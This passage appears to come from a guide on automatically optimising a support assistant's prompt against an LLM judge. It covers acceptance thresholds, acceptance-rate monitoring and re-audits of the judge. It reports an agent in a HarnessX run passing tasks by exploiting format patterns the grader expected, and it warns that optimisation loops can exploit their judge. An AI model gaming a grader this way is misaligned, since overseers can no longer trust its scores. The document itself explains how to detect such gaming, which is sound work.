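How strict the gate should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *SAGE* makes this explicit by counting a broken case as λ times as bad as a repaired case is good. If a share w of the cases that change are repairs, the edit is worthwhile when w exceeds λ(1 − w), which means

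w > λ / (1 + λ).

The same formula applies to whole candidates. If a false accept is λ times as bad as a missed improvement, the team should keep a candidate only when the probability that it is better exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The table also shows how many cases an edit must repair, while breaking none, to pass *SAGE*'s statistical test at the 5% level.

| Cost of a false accept, relative to a false reject (λ) | Required probability | Repairs needed with nothing broken |
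|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 67% | 8 |
| 4 | 80% | 14 |
| 9 | 90% | 29 |

ZayxShawn's betting test matches the first row because it gives wins and losses equal weight. The support team can compare these thresholds with the shares of accepted changes that are real improvements, calculated earlier. If 30% of candidates are real improvements, only 31% of the changes the lenient judge accepts are. Relying on that judge would make sense only if missing an improvement were more than twice as bad as adopting a useless or harmful change. A judge that rejects 90% of bad candidates raises the share to 81%, which is enough when λ is 4 but not when it is 9.

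A false refund promise could easily do more than nine times as much harm as a slightly colder reply, but with 36 messages per round, hardly any candidate would achieve 29 repairs and no breakages. The team would do better to use separate mechanical checks for the most harmful mistakes and a lower λ for tone and clarity. *SAGE* penalises broken cases heavily because it assumes that nobody will undo an accepted edit. If bad edits can be found within a week and reversed in minutes, false accepts do less harm and the team can take more chances.

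### What to watch once the loop restarts

The acceptance rate is easy to monitor, and the team should track it for recent candidates separately from the whole run. Suppose 30% of candidates are real improvements, and the repaired judge accepts all of them and rejects 90% of the rest. It should then accept about 37% of candidates. In a batch of 20, it would accept 14 or more by chance only about 0.3% of the time, and one or none about 0.1% of the time. Either result is a good reason to pause the loop.

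A normal acceptance rate doesn't mean that the accepted changes are good. Every few acceptances, the team should run the current and original prompts on fresh messages, have people rate the replies, and plot the difference in their ratings beside the difference in the judge's scores. If the gain in the judge's scores keeps growing while the gain in human ratings levels off, the loop has probably started to exploit the judge. Wahi's rule, which raises a warning whenever the held-back score fails to rise with the other score, would give many false alarms on a small set. With eight held-back cases, a real improvement of 5 percentage points changes the expected score by less than half a case, so it is better to compare versions several acceptances apart.

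The team should also read some of the latest winners, because exploits tend to appear late, after the easy improvements. In one *HarnessX* run, an edit in round 10 raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. A review of the agent's steps in the next round showed that the edit helped with most of the newly solved tasks, but that the agent had passed some of them by exploiting regular patterns in the format the grader expected. The score alone would not have revealed this. Even if the team reads ten recent winners and finds nothing wrong, as many as 26% of all recent winners could still be bad.

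Some loops also record whether each edit fixes the cases it was supposed to fix. *HarnessX* found that this helped show when a loop had run out of useful edits. In one run, the share of predicted fixes that came true fell from 80% to zero over four rounds. But the record did not protect against harm in the telecoms run, where most predictions kept coming true until the reminders caused compliance to collapse.

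Once a prompt is in use, the company should record which version produced each reply. Otherwise it can't tell whether a rise in complaints about refunds began with the new prompt or with a new delivery partner.

The judge needs a new audit whenever its model or instructions change, a different model becomes the proposer, or the assistant gets a new task, such as handling cancellations. A new proposer may make mistakes the old one never made, so the measured TNR may not apply to it even if the judge is unchanged. Until the audit is finished, the loop can keep proposing and testing candidates, but a person should approve each one before customers see it.
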